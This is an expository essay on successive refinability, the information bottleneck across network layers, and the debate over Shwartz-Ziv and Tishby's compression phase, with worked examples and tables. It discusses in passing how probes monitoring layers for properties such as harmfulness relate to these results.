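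Any source with finitely many symbols is refinable under Hamming distortion, where D is the probability of getting a symbol wrong. The optimal code sets a threshold λ and uses each symbol as a reconstruction in proportion to how far its probability exceeds λ. Symbols below the threshold never appear in the output. For example, if three symbols have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then at an error rate of 20%, λ is 0.1 and the code uses all three. At 45%, λ is 0.25 and the code drops the rarest. Since λ only rises as the description gets coarser, the coarse code's symbols are always among the fine code's.

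Under Hamming distortion, rare symbols are lost first, because all mistakes count equally and mistakes on rare symbols add little to the average distortion. The bottleneck uses a different rule and can keep a rare property that strongly changes the target. The order of loss therefore depends on the distortion function as well as on X, even when the problem is perfectly refinable.

Logarithmic loss is closer to the loss used to train language models. The receiver assigns a probability to each possible symbol instead of making a single guess, and the distortion is −log₂ of the probability on the true symbol. Each bit of description lowers the best achievable loss by exactly one bit, so R(D) = H(X) − D. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) notes that the Markov condition holds under this loss for every discrete memoryless source, meaning one that draws its symbols independently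 from a fixed distribution. Refinement for the bottleneck, and what it implies for a network's layers, is a separate problem, because the bottleneck scores predictions of Y rather than of X itself.

All these results apply to long blocks. For a block of n symbols, the rate a sender needs exceeds R(D) by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so a block four times as long halves the excess. Zhou and Motani show that describing a refinable discrete source in two stages adds no further excess of this size, as long as both stages are allowed the same chance of missing their distortion targets. A network, though, encodes its inputs one at a time. A long prompt contains many tokens, but they are far from independent, so the block results don't transfer to it directly.

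### A three-symbol problem that is not refinable

Equitz and Cover's counterexample has a source with three values, 1, 2 and 3. The middle value has probability p, the two outer values each have probability (1 − p)/2, and the distortion is |x − x̂|. For p = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45.

| | Coarse description C | Fine description F |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.844 | 0.403 |
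| Rate in bits | 0.017 | 0.311 |
| How often it outputs 1, 2, 3 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| Chance that X = 2, if the output is 1 or 3 | 8.9% | 10% |
| Chance that X = 2, if the output is 2 | 11.1% | – |

With hardly any bits, 2 is a safe output because it is never off by more than one. With more bits, the sender can usually indicate the correct end of the scale, and the value 2 is too rare to justify a separate output. The optimal finer description therefore uses two output symbols, while the optimal coarser one uses three.

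Adding randomness to a two-valued F can produce a three-valued C, so the number of symbols alone doesn't rule out a Markov chain X – F – C. The probabilities do. Every output of F leaves the probability that X is 2 at its prior value of 10%. If C were computed from F alone, the probability given C would be an average of the probabilities given F, so it would also always be 10%. But the optimal C requires probabilities of 8.9% and 11.1%, so no Markov chain X – F – C can contain both optima.

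Let S be the property that X equals 2. The fine description F contains no information about S, while the coarse description C contains about 0.001 bits. Even this small difference means that a feed-forward network can't have F as one layer and C as a later one, because information about S can't increase from one layer to the next. If the best descriptions of some input are related like this, at least one of the two layers must be suboptimal.

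A missing symbol isn't the only way to fail. If p is above 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, the optimal description uses all three symbols at every distortion where it needs any bits at all. Equitz and Cover show that, even then, refinement works only if

(1 + e^{R′(D_C)})(1 + e^{R′(D_F)}) ≤ 2,

where R′ is the slope of the rate-distortion function, with the rate in natural-log units. The slope is negative and becomes steeper as the distortion shrinks, so the second factor is smaller for finer descriptions. With p = 0.2, a coarse description with an average error of 0.675 gives a first factor of 1.6. Refining it to an error of 0.533 gives a product of 2.4, which is too large. Refining it to 0.217 gives 1.92, which is allowed. The coarse description fits inside a much finer one but not inside a slightly finer one.

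### What it costs when refinement fails

Rimoldi (1994), in *Successive refinement of information*, worked out which pairs of rates are achievable whether or not the Markov condition holds. In Zhou and Motani's statement of the result, a sender can reach distortions D_C and D_F if there are reconstructions C and F that meet those limits and satisfy

R₁ ≥ I(X;C) and R₂ ≥ I(X;C,F),

where R₂ is the total rate after both messages. By the identity above, I(X;C,F) is I(X;F) plus I(X;C|F). The second term is the price of a coarse description that contains something the fine one lacks. The sender can choose different reconstructions to reduce that price, for example by making the first message slightly longer than necessary so that it fits better with the second.

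The penalty cannot exceed the rate of the first message, since the sender could ignore that message and transmit the fine description from scratch. In the example with p = 0.1, the penalty is therefore at most 0.017 bits per symbol.

Lastras and Berger (2001), in *All sources are nearly successively refinable*, found limits that hold for every source of independent samples under squared error, whatever the two distortions. They measure the rate loss at each stage, which is the rate used minus the rate-distortion function. Feng and Effros (2003), in *Improved bounds for the rate loss of multiresolution source codes*, later tightened the limits:

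| Where the loss falls | Lastras and Berger | Feng and Effros |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages share it | at most 0.5 bits each | below 0.3802 bits each |
| Coarse stage optimal, loss at the fine stage | at most 1 bit | below 0.7250 bits |
| Fine stage optimal, loss at the coarse stage | at most 0.5 bits, in the limit of small D_F | below 1.1610 bits for any D_F |

All the figures are upper limits in bits per sample, so the actual loss for a given source may be much smaller. Whether the word "nearly" is accurate depends on the rate. A loss of 0.38 bits per sample would add less than 5% to a description that uses eight bits per sample, but it would more than double the rate of one that uses a third of a bit.

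The limits are also too loose to determine whether a single property is retained. A vector of 4,000 independent numbers could lose up to about 1,500 bits at each stage and still satisfy Feng and Effros's bound for a shared loss. A yes-or-no label such as harmfulness takes at most one bit, so a pair of descriptions can be nearly optimal by this standard even if neither contains the label.

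## Can every layer of a network be an optimal compression at once?

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed that the layers of a good network are a series of bottleneck solutions, each more compressed than the last. If trained networks worked this way, the results about optimal encoders would apply at every depth. Each layer would obey the bound I(S;T) ≤ I(S;M), and its β would determine which properties it drops. But a layer can contain only information that was in the layer before it, so it isn't obvious that all the layers can be optimal together.

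### The 2015 proposal

The proposal starts from the Markov chain Y – X – T_1 – … – T_L, in which information about Y that one layer loses cannot come back later. Each layer should therefore keep as much about Y as it can while holding as little as possible about the layer before it. Tishby and Zaslavsky score a layer by

I(T_{ℓ−1};T_ℓ) + β I(Y;T_{ℓ−1}|T_ℓ),

where the second information term is what the layer loses about Y. A lower score is better. They compare moving deeper into the network to lowering β step by step, so early layers would sit at the detailed end of the information curve and late layers at the compressed end.

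The argument for compression is that training data are limited. If a layer uses K codes and there are n training examples, the layer's information about Y, measured on the training data, can exceed its true value by an amount of order K|Y|/√n. K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), so each extra bit about X doubles the possible error, and it takes four times as many examples to offset that.

Tishby and Zaslavsky also conjecture that the best place for a layer is just after a bifurcation. A single neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can separate two classes only with a flat boundary. A flat boundary is the best possible if the inputs are independent of each other within each class. If they are correlated, earlier layers have to transform them first. The same correlations determine where the bifurcations occur, which is why Tishby and Zaslavsky expect the best positions for layers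 to correspond to the bifurcations.

The paper has no experiments, and its authors saw no reason to believe that the training algorithms of the time would reach the optimum. They expected trained layers to move toward it and hoped new algorithms would bring them closer. Whether real layers lie near the curve is an empirical question, but the first question is whether it is mathematically possible for them to do so.

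### Refinement in reverse

Charvin and colleagues show that the layers of a feed-forward network can all be optimal for the same Y, at given sizes I(X;T_ℓ), if and only if the bottleneck problem is successively refinable at those sizes.

Equitz and Cover's condition for successive refinement carries over to the bottleneck, and it doesn't depend on whether the coarse description C or the fine description F comes first. It therefore applies to a network, which reverses the order of refinement by starting with F and removing detail to get C. The condition requires only that F and C are both optimal and that X – F – C is a Markov chain, and a feed-forward network meets the second requirement automatically.

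Here is a case where it works. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y match X 90% of the time. The optimal encoders simply flip X at random with some probability. Suppose the first layer flips X 5% of the time, and the second layer flips the first layer's output 10% of the time:

| | Total chance of a flip | I(X;T) | I(Y;T) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| Second layer | 14% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.7 |

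Both layers lie on the information curve, and β falls with depth as the 2015 proposal requires. Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz (2017) prove in *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* that the same holds for any number of layers. Mahvari, Kobayashi and Zaidi (2020) study the same problem in the refinement direction in *On the Relevance-Complexity Region of Scalable Information Bottleneck*. After each message, the receiver knows as much about Y as a single message of the same total length could convey.

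This example contradicts a theorem in *Layer-wise Learning of Stochastic Neural Networks with Information Bottleneck* (Nguyen and Choi, 2017). According to the theorem, two layers cannot both be optimal if Y is uncertain given X, unless the later layer is independent of the earlier one or keeps everything the earlier one holds about X and Y. The second layer above meets neither exception, yet both layers are optimal. So the theorem can't be right as stated, and the conflict between layers is not as general as Nguyen and Choi suggest.

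Charvin and colleagues establish refinability for three kinds of problem:

- **X and Y are jointly Gaussian**, with any number of dimensions. Here one can compress X optimally, treat the result as a new input, and compress that optimally, and the outcome is still optimal for the original X. This is stronger than refinability. It also supports the way Tishby and Zaslavsky score layers, since their score compares each layer only with the one before it.
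- **X and Y have two values each**, with any joint distribution. The proof covers two layers.
- **Y is a function of X.** This case looks the most relevant to image classifiers, but it turns out to be nearly empty.

Mahvari, Kobayashi and Zaidi (2021), in *Scalable Vector Gaussian Information Bottleneck*, worked out the achievable rates for Gaussian vectors when the receiver has some information of its own. They then trained neural networks to classify handwritten digits from either one description of 20 numbers or two successive descriptions of 10 numbers each. After training on clean images only, the one-stage network's accuracy on noisy images fell as low as 40%. The two-stage network did better, but its representation was more complex. Building in a refinable structure may therefore be useful, though this is one small experiment.

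### Testing whether one layer fits inside another

For other problems, Charvin and colleagues give a geometric test. Each code t comes with a distribution p(x|t), which is what a reader should believe about the input after seeing that code. If C is computed from F, then

p(x|c) = Σ_f p(f|c) p(x|f),

so the beliefs that go with a coarse code are an average of those that go with fine codes. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the fine distributions. If some coarse distribution lies outside it, F cannot be an earlier layer and C a later one. If all of them lie inside, the two layers are compatible, provided that none of the fine distributions is a weighted combination of the others. A computer can check this with a linear program.

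The two-bit example with A and S fails this test. At β = 10, the optimal encoder is practically a copy of A, so its two codes give the following beliefs about the input (A,S):

| | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, first code | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine, second code | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coarse (β = 2), first code | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Any average of the fine distributions gives (1,1) and (1,0) the same probability, but the coarse distribution gives them different probabilities because the encoder at β = 2 retains a little information about S that the encoder at β = 10 does not. A network whose first layer is optimal at β = 10 therefore can't have a second layer that is optimal at β = 2. If the first layer is instead a full copy of X, every distribution lies inside the hull, so this conflict doesn't arise.

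Charvin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they drew random joint distributions for an X and a Y with three values each. The test usually failed while the finer encoder had only two codes. The hull of two codes is a line segment, but the optimal distributions move along a slight curve as compression changes. A third code makes the hull a triangle, which can contain the curve.

### How large is the failure?

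If two optimal encoders don't fit together, the natural measure of the failure is I(X;C|F), the information about X that C holds and F lacks. But the bottleneck problem specifies only how C relates to X and how F relates to X, and not how C and F relate to each other. Charvin and colleagues therefore take the most favourable joint distribution:

UI(X : C∖F) = min I(X;C|F), over all joint distributions that preserve both encoders.

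This is the unique information that C holds about X, compared with F. It is zero if and only if C could be computed from F. It also limits how far a coarse optimal encoder can exceed a fine one on any property S of the input. S depends on the encoders only through X, so I(S;C|F) is at most I(X;C|F), and

I(S;C) ≤ I(S;F) + UI(X : C∖F).

In the two-bit example, the unique information is about 0.005 bits, roughly 0.5% of the 1.005 bits that the two encoders together hold about X.

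The failures that Charvin and colleagues found were also small. For each problem, they looked for the pair of sizes with the largest unique information as a share of all the information the two encoders held about X. This maximum was typically about 1%. It ranged from 0.31% to 2.03% in the six problems they present in detail, and never exceeded 5.4% in any they tried. It did not seem to grow with problem size, but even the largest problems had only 20 inputs and 10 targets. The probabilities were also randomly drawn, and nobody has proved a general limit.

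The unique information often dropped sharply when the finer encoder passed a bifurcation, because a new code suddenly widens that encoder's hull. This is another reason to design networks with layers just after bifurcations, besides Tishby and Zaslavsky's argument about flat boundaries. It is not evidence that training puts layers there.

It is also unclear what 1% means in practice. *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) points out that whether unique information is zero has a clear meaning in terms of decisions, but its size when it isn't zero does not. Charvin and colleagues likewise know of no link between its size and the extra bits that a two-stage code would need. And a real network can't violate the Markov chain, so the failure must instead be that at least one layer falls below the information curve.

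In the two-bit example, if the first layer is A, the best second layer with the same size as the β = 2 encoder, 0.69 bits, flips A about 5.7% of the time. It holds 0.402 bits about Y, compared with 0.405 for the optimal encoder of that size, a loss that would make little difference to a network. So for small problems, a lack of refinability is less of an obstacle to near-optimal layers than the all-or-nothing theorem suggests.

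### Targets that the input determines

In many classification problems, each input has one correct label, so Y = f(X). Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) argue in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that this holds for most real training sets, if only because each image usually appears once, with one label. The information curve is then a straight line with slope 1 up to I(X;T) = H(Y), and flat after that.

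An encoder can trivially reach any point on the rising part by outputting the correct label with probability α and a blank otherwise, which makes I(X;T) and I(Y;T) both equal to αH(Y). A whole network can do this if its first layer outputs the label and each later layer replaces some of the remaining labels with blanks. Every layer is then optimal, but the first has already solved the task and the others only discard information about the label. Charvin and colleagues use this construction to prove refinability for this case, and they agree that it is not very interesting.

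When Y is a function of X, the bottleneck objective doesn't favour an encoder that merges similar classes over one that forgets labels at random. Kolchinsky and colleagues give the example of an encoder that merges border collies with golden retrievers before it merges either with teapots. Armstrong's result that an encoder needs only a sufficient summary of X explains why the objective doesn't favour this encoder. Y is itself such a summary, so the problem reduces to compressing Y in order to predict Y, and every bit stored is equally useful for that prediction.

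Varying β doesn't help either. Every β above 1 selects an exact copy of the label, and at β = 1 all points on the rising part tie, so the idea that β falls gradually with depth is meaningless here. Kolchinsky and colleagues got around this by penalising the square of I(X;T), which selects a different point for each trade-off setting. When they trained networks on handwritten digits with this objective, one network gave 1 and 7 their own separate clusters and merged the other eight digits. Other runs with the same setting grouped the digits differently. The networks were close to the information curve, but the curve did not determine which digits they kept distinct.

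Networks that label every training example correctly pose a further problem. Their last layer determines Y, so every earlier layer does too, and I(Y;T_ℓ) = H(Y) at every depth. The layers therefore can't trade prediction for compression, and can differ only in what else they retain about X. If Y is only close to a function of X, with a small deviation ε, I(Y;T) can differ between layers by at most an amount of order −ε log ε.

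All these layers are on the flat part of the curve, where a layer holds the label and possibly much more. One layer could contain all of S and another none of it beyond what the label reveals, and both would predict Y equally well. Kolchinsky and colleagues saw such extra information in their digit networks when they trained without a compression term. The hidden layer's activations for each digit were spread out, so they contained details of the image that didn't matter for its label.

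For language models, the same text can continue in many ways, so the information curve for next-token prediction isn't a straight line. But most long passages occur only once in a training corpus, each with just one continuation, so computing the curve from the training data leads to the same difficulty.

### One layer for S, another for Y

So far, every layer has served the same target. Yang and colleagues let each layer serve a different variable, which makes it possible to ask for a middle layer that holds S and a later one that holds Y. Let R₁ and R₂ be the bits per input that the middle and later layers may use, and let μ_S and μ_Y be the information they must hold about S and Y. For long blocks of inputs, they prove that these values are achievable if and only if (apart from limiting cases) there are variables U and V, produced from X, such that

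R₁ ≥ I(X;U,V) and R₂ ≥ I(X;V),

μ_S ≤ I(S;U,V) and μ_Y ≤ I(Y;V).

The later layer holds V. The middle layer must also hold V, since it is the later layer's only source, and U is the part that the middle layer doesn't pass on.

Now suppose that S and Y are independent. The middle layer's size then satisfies

I(X;U,V) ≥ I(S,Y;U,V)
= I(S;U,V) + I(Y;U,V|S)
≥ I(S;U,V) + I(Y;U,V)
≥ μ_S + μ_Y.

The first step is the data processing inequality, which applies because U and V depend on S and Y only through X. The second splits the information into information about S and information about Y given S. The third holds because S and Y are independent, so knowing S can't reduce the information U and V provide about Y. The last follows from the requirements on the two layers, because U and V together contain at least as much information about Y as V does.

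If S and Y are independent fair bits and both must survive in full, the middle layer needs 2 bits. S alone needs only 1 bit, so the middle layer can't be an optimal compression for S. Yang and colleagues use two independent variables of this kind as their counterexample to refinability. They reason that a layer that holds S in as few bits as possible holds nothing about Y, so later layers can't get Y from it.

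The middle layer needs fewer bits if S and Y share information. If they are fair bits that match for 89% of inputs, the pair contains only 1.5 bits, so the layer needs 1.5 bits instead of 2. In some cases, both layers can even be optimal for their own targets. Yang and colleagues show that this is possible when X is a fair bit and the two targets are noisy copies of it, one sometimes flipped and the other sometimes erased, as long as the earlier layer is at least as large as the later one. Joint optimality depends on whether the best encoder for one variable can be computed from the best encoder for the other.

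For a safety property, the failure in the independent case is not a serious obstacle. A monitor needs the middle layer to contain S, but the layer doesn't have to be as small as possible, and one with thousands of numbers has room for one more bit.

The requirement μ_S is a bigger problem. In the multi-layer bottleneck, the designer requires the middle layer to hold S, but ordinary training scores only the prediction of Y, so it rewards carrying S only if S helps later layers predict Y. Nor does it explicitly penalize carrying S, because, as Kolchinsky and colleagues note, the usual loss has no term that rewards compression. In the notation used here, this is the limit of infinite β. An S that is irrelevant to the task could survive through many layers or disappear in the first, and the optimality conditions don't determine which.

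### What a finer layer guarantees

By the data processing inequality, the earlier layers of any feed-forward network, even an untrained one, hold at least as much information about S as the later ones. This is true with or without refinability, which adds only that all the layers could be optimal at the same time.

The Markov chain also guarantees that F is at least as good as C for making decisions. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, define a decision problem by the probabilities of the inputs, a set of possible actions, and a reward that depends on the input and the action. Someone who sees only a representation of the input picks the action with the highest expected reward. In 1953, David Blackwell proved that F is at least as good as C in every decision problem if and only if C can be produced from F without looking at X again. If C can be produced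 this way, someone with F can produce it and then do whatever someone with C would have done. The converse is harder to prove.

The reward can depend on S. For example, a monitor might lose 100 points for letting a harmful request through and 1 point for blocking a harmless one. Whatever the penalties are, the best monitor that reads an earlier layer does at least as well as the best monitor that reads a later one.

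Optimal encoders do not always satisfy this. Charvin and colleagues show that refinement between two sizes is possible exactly when there are optimal encoders at those sizes such that the finer one is at least as good for every decision, including decisions unrelated to Y. When refinement fails, the coarser encoder is better for some decision. In the two-bit example, guessing S is one such decision. The encoder at β = 2 allows a correct guess about 52% of the time, while the finer encoder at β = 10 allows only 50%, which is chance.

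A monitor on an earlier, finer layer can do at least as well as one on a later layer if there is no limit on how it reads the layer. To match a monitor on layer 20, a monitor on layer 10 might have to compute layers 11 to 20 itself. A linear probe can't do that, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the tool that most researchers use.

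## What did Saxe and colleagues find when they tested the theory?

Tishby and Zaslavsky's 2015 proposal included no experiments. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks and reported that their layers settled close to the information curve, with β falling from layer to layer. The networks also seemed to spend most of their training discarding information about the input. If networks did this in general, then as training went on they would lose information about any property S that doesn't help predict the target, and the late layers would lose the most. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment, varied its parts one at a time, and traced most of the apparent loss to how it was measured.

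### The 2017 experiment

Each input consisted of 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. A yes-or-no rule set the label, and rotating the sphere never changed it. Putting patterns that are rotations of each other in the same group gives 64 groups, and the label depends only on the group. Identifying the group takes at most 6 bits, so at least 6 of the 12 bits of information in an input are irrelevant to the task, and an optimal encoder would drop them.

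Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used feed-forward networks whose layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between −1 and 1. They trained the networks for up to 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They repeated the training with 50 random sets of starting weights.

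To measure information in bits, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into. They could then calculate I(X;T) and I(Y;T) for each layer by running all 4,096 patterns through the network and counting the results. Plotting one quantity against the other gives the information plane. Each layer is a point that moves as training proceeds, and the information curve is a boundary that no point can cross.

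The points moved in two phases. I(Y;T) rose during the fitting phase, which took a few hundred epochs, and I(X;T) fell during the much longer compression phase. During compression, networks trained on 85% of the patterns mostly kept gaining information about the label, while those trained on only 5% lost some of it.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that deep networks avoid overfitting, which means doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones, largely because of compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of SGD. After about 350 epochs, the average weight update became smaller than its variation from batch to batch, so the weights began to wander. They argued that this wandering, or diffusion, erases information about X that is not needed to keep the training loss low.

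They also checked the final layers against the bottleneck equations. For each layer, they took its predictions p(y|t), computed the encoder the equations give for each β, and picked the β whose encoder came closest to the layer's own. The match was close, and β fell with depth, as the 2015 proposal required, but the comparison used the layer's binned encoder.

### Tanh units and ReLU units

Saxe and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. Then they replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which is more common in practice. ReLU has no upper limit, so they used 100 equal bins between the lowest and highest activations during training. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase.

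The result also held on a larger task, the MNIST digits, where Saxe and colleagues estimated I(X;T) by assuming a little Gaussian noise on each activation instead of binning. The tanh network compressed again, but the ReLU network compressed only in its final layer, whose units level off at both ends as tanh does. Two other activation functions fit this pattern. Softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, gave modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, gave none.

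A model with a single hidden neuron shows why. Let X be a normally distributed number with variance 1, and let the neuron compute h = tanh(wX). Put h into one of 30 equal bins and call the result T. Since X determines T, the measured information is just the entropy of the bins:

I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the probability that h lands in bin i. For w = 0.1, nearly all outputs fall into a few bins around zero, and the formula gives about 2.6 bits. For w = 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, which gives about 4.9 bits. For w = 10, most outputs crowd into the two end bins, and the figure falls to about 2.0. As w grows further, it approaches 1 bit, because only the sign of X still affects the bin.

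With a tanh neuron, the measured information rises and then falls as the weight w grows. Weights do grow in training, and they almost have to, because tanh is nearly linear around zero and a network of linear neurons can't learn a nonlinear rule. With a ReLU neuron, half the inputs give exactly zero and the other half spread over more bins as w increases, so the measured information keeps rising.

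Tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so h determines X at all of these weights. ReLU sends all negative inputs to zero, which destroys the differences between them. Yet in the measurements, the tanh neuron appears to lose information and the ReLU neuron appears to gain it.

The choice of bins matters as much as the choice of function. Saxe and colleagues also tried bins evenly spaced in the neuron's input, wX, instead of its output. Where tanh is flat, each of these bins covers only a narrow range of outputs. Most layers of the same tanh network no longer compressed when measured with these bins.

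The 2018 conference version focused mainly on the activation function and stated that ReLU does not exhibit a compression phase. The 2019 journal version limited this claim to standard training procedures. It also added to the abstract that the original claims reflect the assumptions needed to get a finite value for mutual information. This point is more fundamental because it applies to every activation function.

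### Infinite or constant information

A real number has infinitely many digits, so a layer that determines a continuous input exactly holds infinitely many bits about it. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that I(X;T_ℓ) is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights if part of the input's distribution has a continuous density and the activation function is tanh, the sigmoid or leaky ReLU (which has a small slope below zero instead of being flat). With plain ReLU, I(X;T_ℓ) can be finite because the function's flat half may leave a layer with only finitely many values.

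With a finite set of inputs, I(X;T_ℓ) is finite but hardly more useful. A tanh network almost always gives different inputs different activations, so I(X;T_ℓ) equals H(X), which is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns. It could change only if two patterns produced exactly the same activations. The same reasoning underlies the result that language models almost surely never map two prompts to the same representation.

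The true I(X;T) therefore stayed at 12 bits throughout the 2017 experiment, apart from rounding by the computer. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) recomputed the measurements with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves converged to this constant. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest and last tanh layers lost information, near the end of training, when their outputs were so close to ±1 that the computer rounded them.

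Coarse bins also make comparisons between layers misleading. A layer of two neurons with 30 bins each has 900 possible states, so its measured information can't exceed 9.8 bits, even if it holds more. A layer of ten neurons doesn't have this problem. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) points out that this limit could explain why measured information fell from layer to layer in a network whose layers got narrower. Geiger cites a network by Schiemer and Ye with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons. At every stage of training, the fourth layer had more measured information about the input than the third, which is impossible for the true quantity.

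The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the layers and not to the binned copies. The fourth layer is computed from the third layer's exact activations, so its binned copy can contain differences that binning removed from the third layer's.

Wide layers have the opposite problem. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the usual type for images, on MNIST and sorted each neuron's output into only two bins. Nearly all of the 10,000 test images still had different binned states, in every layer and at every epoch. A layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible states, far more than there are images. The measured information stayed at its maximum of about 13.3 bits while the network learned to classify digits almost perfectly.

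### Linear networks

One might suspect that a better estimator would bring the compression phase back. To rule this out, Saxe and colleagues turned to a case that needs no estimator. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies by a matrix. They drew Gaussian inputs and generated the targets with a random linear "teacher" network plus noise, then trained a linear "student" to match them. If W is the product of the student's weight matrices up to some layer, that layer's activity is WX. It still determines too much about X to give a finite answer, so they assumed Gaussian noise of variance σ² on top of it. The information is then

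I(X;T) = ½ log₂ det(Id + WΣWᵀ/σ²),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Id is the identity matrix. The calculation is exact once σ² is fixed, but the noise is still an assumption, and the network never experiences it.

Under this assumption, the hidden layers of two networks that compute the same function can hold very different amounts of information about the input. In a chain of two weights, for example, the output is w₂w₁X. Suppose X and the assumed noise both have variance 1. The hidden layer then holds about 3.3 bits about X when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, but about 0.007 bits when w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. Both networks output exactly X, so they perform identically on every input, and a theory that predicts performance from this measure cannot be right about both.

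The linear students did not compress, whether or not they generalised well. Together with the tanh and ReLU experiments, this fills all four combinations:

| | Did well on new inputs | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network in the original setting | Tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; one linear network | Linear network with as many training examples as inputs |

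Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new inputs. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that the linear case is limited because every direction in the input had the same variance and the teacher's weights had no preferred direction. In real data, the directions that vary most may also be the most useful.

Linear networks can compress in other settings. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a linear version of the 2017 network with noise added to its layers and saw I(X;T) drop as the narrow layers projected the inputs into a few clusters. They also built a two-neuron leaky-ReLU network that compresses. So measured compression can also have causes other than an activation function that levels off at both ends.

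### Training without randomness

If random weight updates caused compression, training without that randomness should prevent it. Saxe and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from the whole training set and so has no random sampling. The tanh networks compressed about equally under both methods, and the ReLU networks compressed under neither. The change from consistent to noisy updates also occurred in every network trained with SGD, including those that never compressed.

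The diffusion argument also has a gap, because there is no general reason why weights that vary widely between training runs should make each network's layers uninformative about its inputs. Each run ends with one set of weights, so even if the wandering makes the final weights as varied as the training loss allows, that variation is across runs. I(X;T) depends on how uncertain the input remains once the activations of a layer in one trained network are known.

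### Relevant and irrelevant inputs

These results seem to conflict with the common-sense view that a network must ignore pure-noise inputs to perform well. Saxe and colleagues tested this with another linear student, which had 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that did not because the teacher's weights on them were zero. They calculated the hidden layer's information about each group separately, as well as the total.

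The layer's total information about the input did not go through a compression phase. Information about the relevant inputs rose strongly, while information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. This selective compression happened during fitting, while the network was still learning the relevant inputs, rather than in a separate later phase, and it was not visible in the total.

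For the question of what happens to S, this is the most important experiment in the paper. It is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether training removes what the task does not need, and the answer is partly yes. How much it shows depends on the assumed noise. Consider one hidden unit that computes aR + S, where R is relevant, S is irrelevant, both have variance 1, and the assumed noise also has variance 1. Its information about S is

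I(S;T) = ½ log₂[(a² + 2)/(a² + 1)].

As a grows from 0 to 3, the unit's information about S falls from 0.5 bits to about 0.07, even though the weight on S stays the same. It falls because the relevant signal in the same unit gets stronger. Total information about the two inputs rises from 0.5 to 1.7 bits.

Someone reading the activations of a wider layer might still be able to separate the two signals. If the layer has as many units as there are inputs, as in the 100-unit layers that Saxe and colleagues used for their other linear networks, its weight matrix is almost always invertible, and anyone with the exact activations could recover every irrelevant input. In the experiment, those inputs became weaker relative to noise and to the other signals. That could make them harder for a real probe to find, but it isn't the same as removing them.

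### The replies

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby objected while the conference paper was still under public review on OpenReview. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that the response was titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". In it, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues added two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later tried their own estimator on the ReLU example and saw both phases.

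Part of this dispute was about which finite number to compute, since the true value doesn't vary. Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) argued for adaptive estimators, whose bins or noise scale with each layer's activations at each epoch. According to Geiger, they found compression in some ReLU networks but not on average. Depending on the starting weights, the measured information could fall and then rise, rise and then fall, only rise, or stay the same. Compression became visible in ReLU networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Adaptive bins stop a layer from appearing to compress merely because all its activations shrink. But they also make the results hard to interpret, because the bins are narrowest where the data are dense.

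Goldfeld and colleagues instead put the noise into the network itself. Every hidden neuron added a little Gaussian noise to its output during both training and testing, and later layers received the noisy values. I(X;T) is then finite and describes the network as it runs. On MNIST, networks made about 50 errors with or without small amounts of noise.

Their smallest example has one noisy tanh neuron and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. At the start, the weight is zero and all four inputs give the same output, so the output carries no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart and the information rises, towards a maximum of 2 bits if all four are distinguishable. Then the outputs for the first class approach the lower limit of tanh and merge. If they merged completely, only 0.81 bits would remain, which is the entropy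 of a 75–25 split.

The same thing happened in the noisy version of the 2017 network. I(X;T) fell as inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters, so that the noise blurred them together. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to keep neurons away from the flat ends of tanh, the clusters and the compression both disappeared. Accuracy on new inputs was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it. They also showed that the entropy of the binned activations tracks clustering in ordinary networks without noise. In their view, the 2017 experiment had observed real clustering, not a loss of information.

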